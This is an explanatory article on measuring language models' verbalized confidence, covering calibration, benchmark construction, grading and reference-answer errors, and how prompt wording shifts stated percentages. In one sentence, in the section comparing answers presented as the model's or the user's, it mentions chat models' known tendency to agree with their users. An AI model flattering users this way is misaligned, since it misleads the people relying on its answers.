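# Measuring a language model's stated confidence in factual claims, and why the mean can mislead

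## Stated confidence, accuracy and calibration

A user who asks a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) a factual question can ask in the same message for the probability that its answer is correct. For example, when asked who the third president of the United States was, the model might reply "Thomas Jefferson" and add "90%". That percentage is the model's *stated confidence*, which is the probability, written by the model as a number, that a given answer or claim is correct. Researchers also call it verbalized confidence or verbalized probability.

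Models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so readers could use a reliable percentage to decide which answers to check. Jefferson was the third president, but one correct answer doesn't show whether 90% was the right confidence to state. Judging that takes many more exchanges of the same kind, and a few terms that are easy to mix up.

### The basic terms

Take a set of $n$ answers. Write $c_i$ for the stated confidence in answer $i$, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Write $y_i$ for its *correctness label*, the mark that the answer gets from comparison with a reference: 1 if right, 0 if wrong. For the Jefferson answer, $c = 0.9$ and $y = 1$. *Mean confidence* is the average of the stated numbers, and *accuracy* is the share of answers marked right:

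$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad \bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The *confidence gap* is the difference $\bar c - \bar y$. It is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) measured it for eleven open and closed models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, using questions that ranged from science trivia to logic problems from the American law-school admission test. Across all the questions, the models gave their favoured answers an average confidence of 88%, and 79% of those answers were correct, a gap of 9 percentage points.

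The gap only sets one average against another. *Calibration* demands agreement between confidence and accuracy at each level: of the answers given 80%, 80% are right, and of the answers given 60%, 60% are. In symbols, for every level $p$ that the model uses,

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid c_i = p) = p$$

*Discrimination* is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is high if $c_i > c_j$ for most pairs of a right answer $i$ and a wrong answer $j$.

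In an invented example, a model answers twenty questions, ten with a stated confidence of 0.9 and ten with 0.6. It gets eight of the first ten right and four of the other ten. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.60, so the gap is +0.15. The model is miscalibrated at both levels, because it is right 80% of the time at 0.9 and 40% of the time at 0.6. Its stated confidence is still somewhat informative about which answers are right, since it averages 0.80 for right answers and 0.675 for wrong ones. Someone who knew this record could use the stated confidences by adjusting them downward.

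Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system which guesses at random on questions with two possible answers, and reports 50% confidence every time, is perfectly calibrated even though its stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Why one answer cannot refute "90%"

Suppose the model had replied "John Adams", again at 90%. The answer would be wrong, but the 90% might still be well calibrated, because a confidence of 90% allows for one error in ten. A right answer proves little either, since it is compatible with both 60% and 99%. A single answer can refute a stated confidence only if the answer is wrong at 100% or right at 0%.

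*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the psychological research up to that time, gives an extreme example of poor calibration. If a person gives a proposition a probability of .7 and it turns out false, that does not invalidate the assessment. But if the person gives .7 to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 turn out true, something is wrong with the assessments. The problem is evident across the whole set, even though nobody can tell which individual assessments were wrong.

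Measuring calibration takes many answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right. A perfectly calibrated model with independent errors would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time, so this result doesn't settle whether the model is overconfident. If the model instead got 70 right out of 100, the chance of a calibrated model doing that badly or worse would be below one in a million. Small calibration errors are much harder to detect. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says .2 where .35 would be correct and .8 where .7 would be. In their preliminary results, this person could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test.

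There is also a philosophical reason to look at many answers. On the subjectivist view, a probability is a degree of belief, and there is no "correct" number in the world to compare it with. The statistician A. P. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, saw it as an advantage of calibration that nobody has to know the "true" probability of rain on a given day, because forecasts are compared with what actually happened. *The calibration question* (1984), a paper in a philosophy of science journal, objects to long-run frequency as the criterion on the grounds that it has no bearing on the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a characteristic of an assessor's entire body of opinion. The two positions disagree about what calibration is, but on either one, the Jefferson "90%" can't be graded by itself.

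### From weather forecasts to quiz questions

Weather forecasters faced this problem first, and they could check each forecast within a day or so. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that each forecast include a number for how certain the forecaster was. Of 1,951 predictions he had made himself, those he marked 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, those marked 4 came true 93.8% of the time, and those marked 3 ("doubtful") came true 78.7% of the time. Cooke's marks showed what is now called discrimination, since forecasts with higher marks came true more often. The marks were not probabilities, so they cannot be compared with these percentages to see whether they were too high or too low.

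Forecasters who did use probabilities had mixed results at first. In 1951, a researcher named Williams collected 1,095 predictions from eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City, who overestimated the chance of rain or snow across most of the probability scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect a natural form of hedging, since the public forgives a false warning of rain more readily than a missed one. By 1967–68, the United States Weather Bureau's rain forecasts for the period immediately ahead differed from the observed frequencies by only .03 on average. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited this close match to forecasters' years of experience with probabilities.

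Dawid put calibration in the form that most later work uses. For each value $\omega$, he takes the days on which the forecast probability of rain was close to $\omega$, finds the proportion $p$ of those days on which it rained, and plots $p$ against $\omega$. A well-calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal. He also warned that, like the 50% guesser, someone who always forecasts the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated, though no one would call the forecasts good. His main theorem implies that a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and whose probabilities obey the laws of probability theory, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, whatever the record so far. The forecaster's own probabilities therefore can't reveal a miscalibration, so calibration has to be tested by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

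Psychologists extended the question from weather forecasts to tasks that tested people's knowledge. Oskamp's 1962 study distinguished mean confidence, accuracy and calibration. His judges looked at 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients, decided whether each man had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons, and gave a probability for each decision. Undergraduates were right on 70% of the profiles, with a mean confidence of .78. Oskamp then trained half of them to read the profiles, which raised their accuracy from 67% to 73% and left their confidence unchanged. He gave the other half feedback on their calibration, and their confidence dropped from .78 to .74 while their accuracy stayed at 68%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in both groups, but only the first group became better at reading profiles, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

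The best-known experiments are by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, published in 1977 and summarised in the previous year's review. Their subjects chose between two answers and gave a probability from .5 to 1 that the choice was right. On nearly impossible material, such as judging whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, people were right 53% of the time, and Lichtenstein and colleagues found no sign of calibration. Subjects who had first studied ten labelled samples of European and American handwriting identified 71% of new samples correctly and were much better calibrated than subjects who had studied the samples without labels. On general-knowledge questions, subjects were overconfident on hard items and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists now call the hard-easy effect.

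Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) report that when people give an answer with 90% confidence, they are typically correct about 75% of the time. Answers that people gave with complete certainty were wrong about 20% of the time, yet people were willing to bet money on them.

### Two ways to get a confidence without asking

Unlike with a quiz contestant, a researcher can sometimes look at a language model's probabilities directly. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the string "Thomas Jefferson" is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the question and the tokens before it. *Token confidence* is confidence computed from such probabilities, rather than by asking the model how confident it is.

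The same claim can be written as many different strings, and a model gives each string its own probability. "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Jefferson" all express the same answer and split its probability, so each can have a low probability even if the model hardly ever names anyone else. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) make this their main argument for having models state their confidence as a number. They note that one can sometimes add up the probabilities of the paraphrases, but that a complex claim has too many to list.

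*Sample agreement* does not depend on the wording. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates the share of replies that match the answer under study. If eight replies out of ten name Jefferson, the agreement is 0.8. This takes ten requests instead of one, and a person or a program has to decide which replies mean the same thing.

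Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text without token probabilities. Tian and colleagues faced this limit with several models widely used in 2023, so they estimated the probabilities from the agreement among ten samples per question. Asking a model to state its confidence takes only one request and a text reply, which largely explains why the method is so common in work on closed models. Stated confidence can also be better calibrated. For GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for sample agreement, where 0 is perfect. For Claude 1 on science questions, however, stated confidence did somewhat worse, with an error of 0.265 against 0.216 for sample agreement.

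### The first experiments on language models

Two papers from 2022 opened the subject for language models. The larger is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The team studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and measured the probability that the model assigned to each letter. In this format the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. However, replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

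They then applied the method to the models' own answers. After a model answered an open question, the researchers showed it the question again with that answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and took the probability the model gave to "(A)" as its confidence, which they called P(True). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further, mainly on short-answer tasks.

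P(True) is a token probability that the model never writes down, so it is not stated confidence, even though the question is put in words. Neither is the paper's other measure, P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has answered. Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each training question and trained an added output of the model to predict the share that were right. After training on trivia, P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions but uniformly low on a task of completing the last word of a passage. They also tried a version in which the model replied in words with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They set it aside after early experiments showed no major gains, though they thought it worth returning to.

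Lin and colleagues had studied that version two months earlier. They had GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems of varying difficulty. They then trained it to follow each answer with a percentage, using its actual accuracy on problems of that type as the target. They tested it on two sets of other arithmetic problems. One set had questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208, which were much easier for GPT-3 than the training problems. The other set was multiplication and division.

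The paper claims the first known demonstration of a model stating calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words, and its abstract reports that calibration held up moderately well on the new problems. But the results varied by question type. On questions with several answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, taken over groups of answers with similar confidence, was 16 percentage points for the stated numbers and 34 for token confidence. On multiplication and division, it was 19 points for the stated numbers and 9 for token confidence, and using the same percentage for every question also came within 9 points.

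The training target for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that whole type of problem, so "10 × 10 = 100" could have a low percentage only because GPT-3 usually fails at two-digit multiplication. A model can also learn from such targets which problems are hard without learning which of its answers are wrong. Kadavath and colleagues raise the same concern about P(IK). They partly tested it by comparing two models with different training data, and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

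Lin and colleagues found that putting fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training on 10,000 problems. A year later, Tian and colleagues got GPT-4 and other chat models to state their confidence as percentages by asking for it in the prompt, without training them to do so.

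## Choosing the claims and marking the answers

Before asking a model for confidence percentages, a researcher has to choose the claims and decide how to mark the answers. Either choice can change the confidence gap by many points, even with the same model.

### Open questions and supplied claims

A researcher can ask an open question and have the model rate its confidence in its answer, as with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every question to have a single, indisputable answer. Asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met would allow two right answers, "Chicago" and the name of a law firm, so the question had to specify "which city" or "which company".

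Alternatively, the researcher supplies a claim and the model only judges it. Michael and colleagues did this with HaluEval, a set of questions, each paired with either a truthful answer or a deliberately false one. This way all the models rate the same claims, whereas with open questions each model rates a different set of answers. But the researcher also decides what share of the claims is true and how plausible the false ones are.

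*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much the choice of false claims affects a model's stated confidence. Kim and Kang gave five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters ready-made answers and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. Average confidence was 18% when the supplied answer belonged to a different question. Confidence was only 5.6 percentage points lower than for the correct answer when the supplied answer was a wrong one that another model had given to the same question.

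The wording of a true answer also affected the models' confidence. TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions, lists several accepted forms of each answer. The models' confidence was 11.4 points higher for the dataset's main form than for the first alternative listed. The main form was usually the one the models would have written. Anyone who supplies claims should therefore publish their exact wording.

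### Probability of truth and confidence in a verdict

With a supplied claim, "How confident are you?" can mean two different things. The model may give the probability that the claim is true. Or it may first decide whether the claim is true or false, and then give the probability that this verdict is correct. If $p_i$ is the model's probability that claim $i$ is true, and its verdict is whichever side it finds more probable, its confidence in the verdict is

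$$v_i = \max(p_i,\; 1 - p_i)$$

If a model gives each of five true claims a 95% probability of being true and each of five false claims a 5% probability, its mean probability of truth is $(5 \times 0.95 + 5 \times 0.05)/10 = 0.50$. Its mean confidence in its verdicts is 0.95, because a 5% probability that a claim is true means a 95% probability that it is false. Someone who reads only "mean confidence: 50%" would conclude that the model was guessing, when it classified all ten claims correctly, with 95% confidence in each.

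Each number also needs its own correctness label. The label for the probability of truth is 1 if the claim is true, and the label for confidence in the verdict is 1 if the verdict is right. Comparing the 50% mean probability of truth with the model's perfect record of verdicts would wrongly show 50 points of underconfidence. The table adds two other invented models that judge the same ten claims.

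| Model | Mean probability of truth | Share of claims that are true | Mean confidence in verdict | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for true claims, 5% for false ones | 50% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% for every claim | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% on average, by guessing |
| 5% for true claims, 95% for false ones | 50% | 50% | 95% | 0% |

The mean probability of truth matches the share of true claims in all three rows, so it doesn't show whether a model knows everything, knows nothing, or has everything backwards.

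Michael and colleagues took the probability the models gave to each supplied HaluEval answer being true, and compared the mean with the 52% of answers that were true. The overconfidence they report here means that the models gave the answers too high a probability of being true on average. This is a tendency to accept claims, and it doesn't establish that the models were too sure of their verdicts.

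The prompt should specify whether the model is to give the probability that the claim is true or the probability that its verdict is correct. If the second is intended, a reply such as "False, 5%" suggests that the model gave the first, because if "false" had only a 5% chance of being correct, the model should have answered "true".

### The chance floor

A model that knows nothing will still get about 50% of true-or-false claims right by guessing, and about 25% of questions with four options. This is the *chance floor*. If a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $m$ options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

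$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

With $k = 0.6$, accuracy is 80% on true-or-false claims, 70% on questions with four options, and close to 60% on open questions, where a lucky guess is rare. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its mean confidence will match these figures. It will therefore be about 20 points higher on true-or-false claims than on open questions, even though the model knows the same amount in both cases.

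The number of answer options also sets a minimum for the stated confidence in the favoured answer. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers when they did not add up to 1. The favoured option among four must then get at least 25%, and the favoured side of a true-or-false claim at least 50%. A mean confidence of 60% is close to the minimum for true-or-false claims but well above it for questions with four options, so a mean over mixed formats is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the results for each format.

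### Difficulty and changing facts

Because of the hard-easy effect, a researcher can get overconfidence or underconfidence from the same models by changing how difficult the questions are. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty and little else. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from United States life tables. When the margin widened from one year to twenty, the models' average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the actual probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

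Many benchmarks contain only questions that models have already failed, which can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose that a calibrated model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. If a researcher keeps only the 20 questions it missed and asks them again, the model will probably repeat most of its mistakes, still with 80% confidence. SimpleQA used a milder form of this filter. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Wei and colleagues found that models consistently overstated their confidence on the finished set, and some of that overconfidence may come from how they chose the questions.

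The correct answer to a question can also change over time. A model trained before a change of president may confidently name the old one, while a newer model's correct answer would be marked wrong if the reference answer is outdated. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, limits its recall questions to facts that do not change, such as the capital of France, and facts as of a stated date, such as who was US president in 1995. SimpleQA has a similar rule, so a question about a character's partner in a television series has to name the season. Its questions also had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

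### Splitting a long answer into claims

Suppose a model writes: "Thomas Jefferson, who was born in Virginia in 1743, became the third president and founded the University of Virginia." A single percentage for this sentence is ambiguous, because it could be the chance that everything in it is right or the share of it that is right. The researcher can avoid this by splitting it into four claims:

- Thomas Jefferson was born in Virginia.
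- Thomas Jefferson was born in 1743.
- Thomas Jefferson was the third president of the United States.
- Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia.

Each claim taken from a biography repeats the person's name, so a marker can check it without seeing the others. If a biography contains four claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. But errors within one answer are often not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get every claim wrong, so forty claims from ten biographies are weaker evidence than forty claims about unrelated subjects.

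Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash for exactly five separately checkable claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, which was not shown the confidences, compared each claim with the subject's Wikipedia article and labelled it supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. The researchers read all 20 claims labelled as contradicted and overturned 15 of those labels.

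The researchers ended up with 83 supported claims, 5 contradicted ones and 12 that could not be settled from the article. Accuracy is 94% if the unsettled claims are excluded and 83% if they count as false, so a report should state how many there were and how it counted them. The researchers checked only the "contradicted" labels by hand, so any false claims that Sonnet had labelled as supported are still among the 83.

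### Ways of marking an answer

The simplest marking rule is exact match, in which a program accepts an answer only if it is the same as the reference, usually ignoring details such as capital letters. This can reject correct answers, such as "It was Jefferson" when the reference is "Thomas Jefferson". Kim and Kang compared exact match with a looser rule that also accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 10.6 points lower on average under exact match. The answers and stated confidences were the same under both rules, so the confidence gap was 10.6 points higher on average. The looser rule can accept wrong answers. If the question asks for the second president and the reference is "Adams", it accepts "John Quincy Adams", who was the sixth.

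A list of accepted aliases, like TriviaQA's, avoids some of these errors, but nobody can list every correct way to write an answer. Many researchers therefore use a model grader, a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer, and marks the answer right or wrong. SimpleQA's grader labels each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", the last of which covers refusals. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its labels and disagreed with only two.

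In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for the cases where this grader was least reliable. They had it grade each response ten times, with a lot of randomness, and read the responses whose grades varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, hedged answers, and numbers that were nearly right. For example, the grader had marked 8,333 United Nations volunteers as incorrect when the reference answer was 8,282.

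Haas and colleagues changed that reference to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, and set similar ranges for other questions according to the kind of quantity. They also told the grader to ignore any extra information, and to accept a hedged answer only if it finally commits to the right candidate. The ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. (The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted.)

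A human audit can check all these methods. The auditor should read a sample of both the answers marked right and those marked wrong, preferably without seeing the stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues audited only the TriviaQA answers marked wrong, so their corrections could raise the measured accuracy but not lower it.

### How marking errors change the gap

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 95 of them are right, so its confidence gap is 0. If the marker wrongly rejects four of the right answers, measured accuracy falls to 91% and the model appears overconfident by 4 percentage points. Any analysis of its nine "confident mistakes" will then include four correct answers.

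More generally, let $a$ be the true accuracy, $\alpha$ the share of right answers that the marker rejects, and $\beta$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + a\alpha - (1-a)\beta$$

In the example, $a = 0.95$, $\alpha = 4/95$ and $\beta = 0$, so marking errors add 0.04 to the gap. When a model is usually right, there are few wrong answers to accept by mistake, so marking errors mostly push the gap towards overconfidence. False acceptances matter more on a hard set. If a model is right 20% of the time and the marker accepts 5% of its wrong answers, those acceptances reduce the gap by 4 points. A larger sample doesn't remove either error, because the marker keeps making the same mistakes.

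Errors in the reference answers also make very high confidence harder to test. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 97%, and will look overconfident if its stated confidence is 99%.

### Audits of factual benchmarks

Wei and colleagues estimate that SimpleQA has an error rate of 3%. Two people had already answered each question independently and agreed. The researchers then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. They found that the grader had wrongly rejected 15 and that the third person had made a mistake in 13. The other 28 revealed problems with the questions or references, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradicted each other. The estimate assumes that the grader never accepted a wrong answer, and it would miss an error that all three people had copied from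 the same source.

Haas and colleagues found problems more often. Of 1,218 SimpleQA questions, they removed 101 that were ambiguous or had sources pointing to different answers, and 44 numerical ones whose sources did not agree closely enough. They removed 12% in total, but that isn't an error rate for SimpleQA as a whole, because they had already reduced the set from 4,326. When choosing between similar questions, they had favoured those that three leading models all got wrong.

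Keeping only the questions that models fail tends to increase the share with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. Discarding every question whose answer is marked correct leaves 190 of those 950. All 50 questions with wrong reference answers also remain, because a correct answer doesn't match the reference, so their share rises from 5% to 21%.

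The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they chose the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. A question went on to human review only if leading models failed it. The research organisation FutureHouse later audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using a literature-search program and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos links the errors to the requirement that models fail each question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not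 have to check its accuracy in full.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked the whole benchmark. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the 1,143 had correct answers and needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect the marking. One question with a wrong official answer was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", but the correct answer is exactly 1.

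The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the questions where the team had changed the wording or the reference answer, and its calibration error fell by more than half. The repair method may explain some of this gain, because the experts could consult answers from language models, and doing so may have brought the new reference answers closer to what models tend to say.

When Zhai and colleagues repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' mean confidence also rose, by between 2 and 11 points depending on the model. A wrong reference answer doesn't lower confidence in this way, because the model never sees it. A model that correctly says "exactly 1" at 95% confidence then counts as confidently wrong.

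## Asking the model for a number

A researcher who has chosen the questions and a marking rule still has to write the request for a confidence. A simple version looks like this:

> Answer the question below in as few words as possible. On the next line, write the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Write nothing else.
>
> Who was the third president of the United States?

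This prompt could instead ask for a phrase such as "very likely", or request the confidence before the answer or in a separate message. It could also ask the model to reason first, or to give several guesses with a probability for each. Any of these changes can affect the measured confidence, even when the answers stay the same.

### An early comparison of prompts

Tian and colleagues compared many of these options on five chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The table gives GPT-3.5's calibration error for six of the prompts.

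| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, confidence in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses, confidences in the same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses, confidences in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, confidence as a phrase in the same reply | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| One guess, confidence in a second request | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
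| Reasoning and one guess, confidence in a second request | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |

On the science questions, the same model's error ranged from 0.065 to 0.340 depending on the prompt. None of the six prompts brought the model close to calibration on TruthfulQA. GPT-3.5 answered the questions again under each prompt, so some of the differences may come from different answers rather than different confidence in the same answers.

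Two broad evaluations followed in 2024, one by Xiong and colleagues and one by Yang and colleagues. According to Meyer and colleagues, these found systematic overconfidence, large effects of the prompt, and no way of asking that was best in every case. Kim and Kang report that Xiong's team also found that sample agreement did better than stated confidence. Tian's team had mostly found the reverse. Several studies from 2026 instead hold the answer fixed and vary only the request for confidence, so any change in the number must come from the request or from randomness in the reply.

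### The scale

Most people already understand a scale from 0 to 100, but models round most of their replies to multiples of 5 and leave much of it unused. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether a coarser scale would work better. They asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a whole number on scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. The prompt explained that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. To compare the scales, they converted each reply $c$ on a scale from $l$ to $u$ into a fraction:

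$$\hat c = \frac{c - l}{u - l}$$

An 18 on the 0–20 scale, for example, becomes 0.9.

They then measured how well the confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Let $H$ be the share of right answers with high confidence, meaning a converted value above a cut-off such as 0.9, and let $F$ be the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Their measure, called meta-d′, comes from the psychology of perception:

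$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The measure is 0 if right and wrong answers get high confidence equally often, and about 1 if 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers get high confidence.

For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ was 1.68 on the 0–5 scale, 1.92 on the 0–20 scale and 1.84 on the 0–100 scale. Every model did worst on the 0–5 scale. After adjustment for task difficulty, every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, including a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check.

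The advantage over 0–100 is small for GPT-5.2, and Dai and Wang used only one prompt template. Their cut-off of 0.9 may also explain some of the coarser scales' poor results, because only the top number counts as high confidence on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, whereas both 19 and 20 count on the 0–20 scale. A researcher loses little by using 0–100 to keep results comparable with earlier work.

Unusual ranges are riskier. When Dai and Wang raised the lowest permitted number to 60, the replies stayed clustered near 100. A reply of 90 converts to 0.9 on a 0–100 scale but to 0.75 on a 60–100 scale, so a model that writes 90 out of habit will look less confident on the second. Models also kept to round numbers on ranges such as 0–73.

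The prompt can offer a list of phrases instead of asking for a number, but the researcher then has to convert each phrase into a probability. Tian and colleagues used a social-media survey in which 123 people had said what such phrases meant to them. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses values from the same survey. "Almost certain" became 0.95 and "likely" became 0.7, so no model could express complete certainty. Phrases gave GPT-3.5 better calibration than a single number did, but raised Llama 2's error on TriviaQA from 0.071 to 0.179. Tian and colleagues concluded that numbers generally worked as well as phrases or better.

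Replacing the survey values with the model's actual accuracy for each phrase on a separate set of questions cut GPT-3.5's error on SciQ to 0.064. But this method uses marked answers to correct the model's confidence, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated the model was to begin with.

### One reply or a second request

Asking for the answer and the confidence in one reply takes half as many requests as asking for them separately, and makes clear which answer the number refers to. With a second request, the researcher can keep the answer fixed and have the model rate it again under a different wording. The first request also doesn't have to mention confidence, and mentioning it might affect the answer.

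In the table, the second request gave GPT-3.5 worse calibration on all three datasets when it made one guess. With two guesses, the second request did about as well on TriviaQA (an error of 0.047 against 0.050) but still did worse on the other two datasets.

Meyer and colleagues found that the effect of asking for confidence separately depends on the model. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence with each answer, then again in a second request. DeepSeek's calibration error rose from 0.029 to 0.133 in the second request, where its mean confidence was only 77.6%, compared with an accuracy of 90.9%. Sonnet's error rose less, from 0.048 to 0.075. Researchers comparing two models should therefore ask both for confidence in the same way, and should not assume that the gap between them would be the same if they asked in the other way.

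### Presenting the answer as the model's or the user's

A researcher who asks for the number in a second request also has to decide where to put the answer. A chat model receives a conversation divided into the user's messages and its own. The researcher can put the answer in the model's message, as if the model had just given it, or include it in the user's message and ask how likely it is to be correct.

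Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the two arrangements in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, mainly on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 academic subjects. For each option, they asked how confident the model was that it was correct, once with the option in the model's message and once with it in the user's.

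The models stated more confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 18 percentage points when they replied with a percentage. It was 27 points when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", close to the "up to 26%" in the paper's abstract. For percentages, the difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

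The same pattern appeared more weakly on two other benchmarks. The average difference was 10 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and 8 on TruthfulQA. For GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the study, the difference on MMLU was 11 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that chat models' known tendency to agree with their users would have had the opposite effect.

They recommend presenting every answer as the user's, because this improved calibration. However, three out of four answers in their main test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration there. Lowering confidence could worsen calibration for a model that is already underconfident in a second request, as DeepSeek Flash was. The test also attributed all four options to the model, regardless of which one it would have chosen, so on MMLU the effect comes from where the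 answer appears and can occur even if the model didn't produce it.

This matters for studies that supply ready-made answers. Kim and Kang put the supplied answers in the model's own message, which may be one reason their models gave plausible wrong answers almost as much confidence as right ones. When they put a model's own earlier answer back in that position, the model's mean confidence changed by at most 2.2 points for any combination of model and dataset.

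### Before or after the answer

A model writes its reply one token at a time, so a confidence stated before the answer cannot be based on that answer. It can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) did.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking a model for its confidence first, then for its answer in a separate prompt. When Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o were asked in the usual way, their confidence depended less on the difficulty of the task than people's does. Separating the two requests significantly reduced overconfidence on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and made confidence depend more on difficulty.

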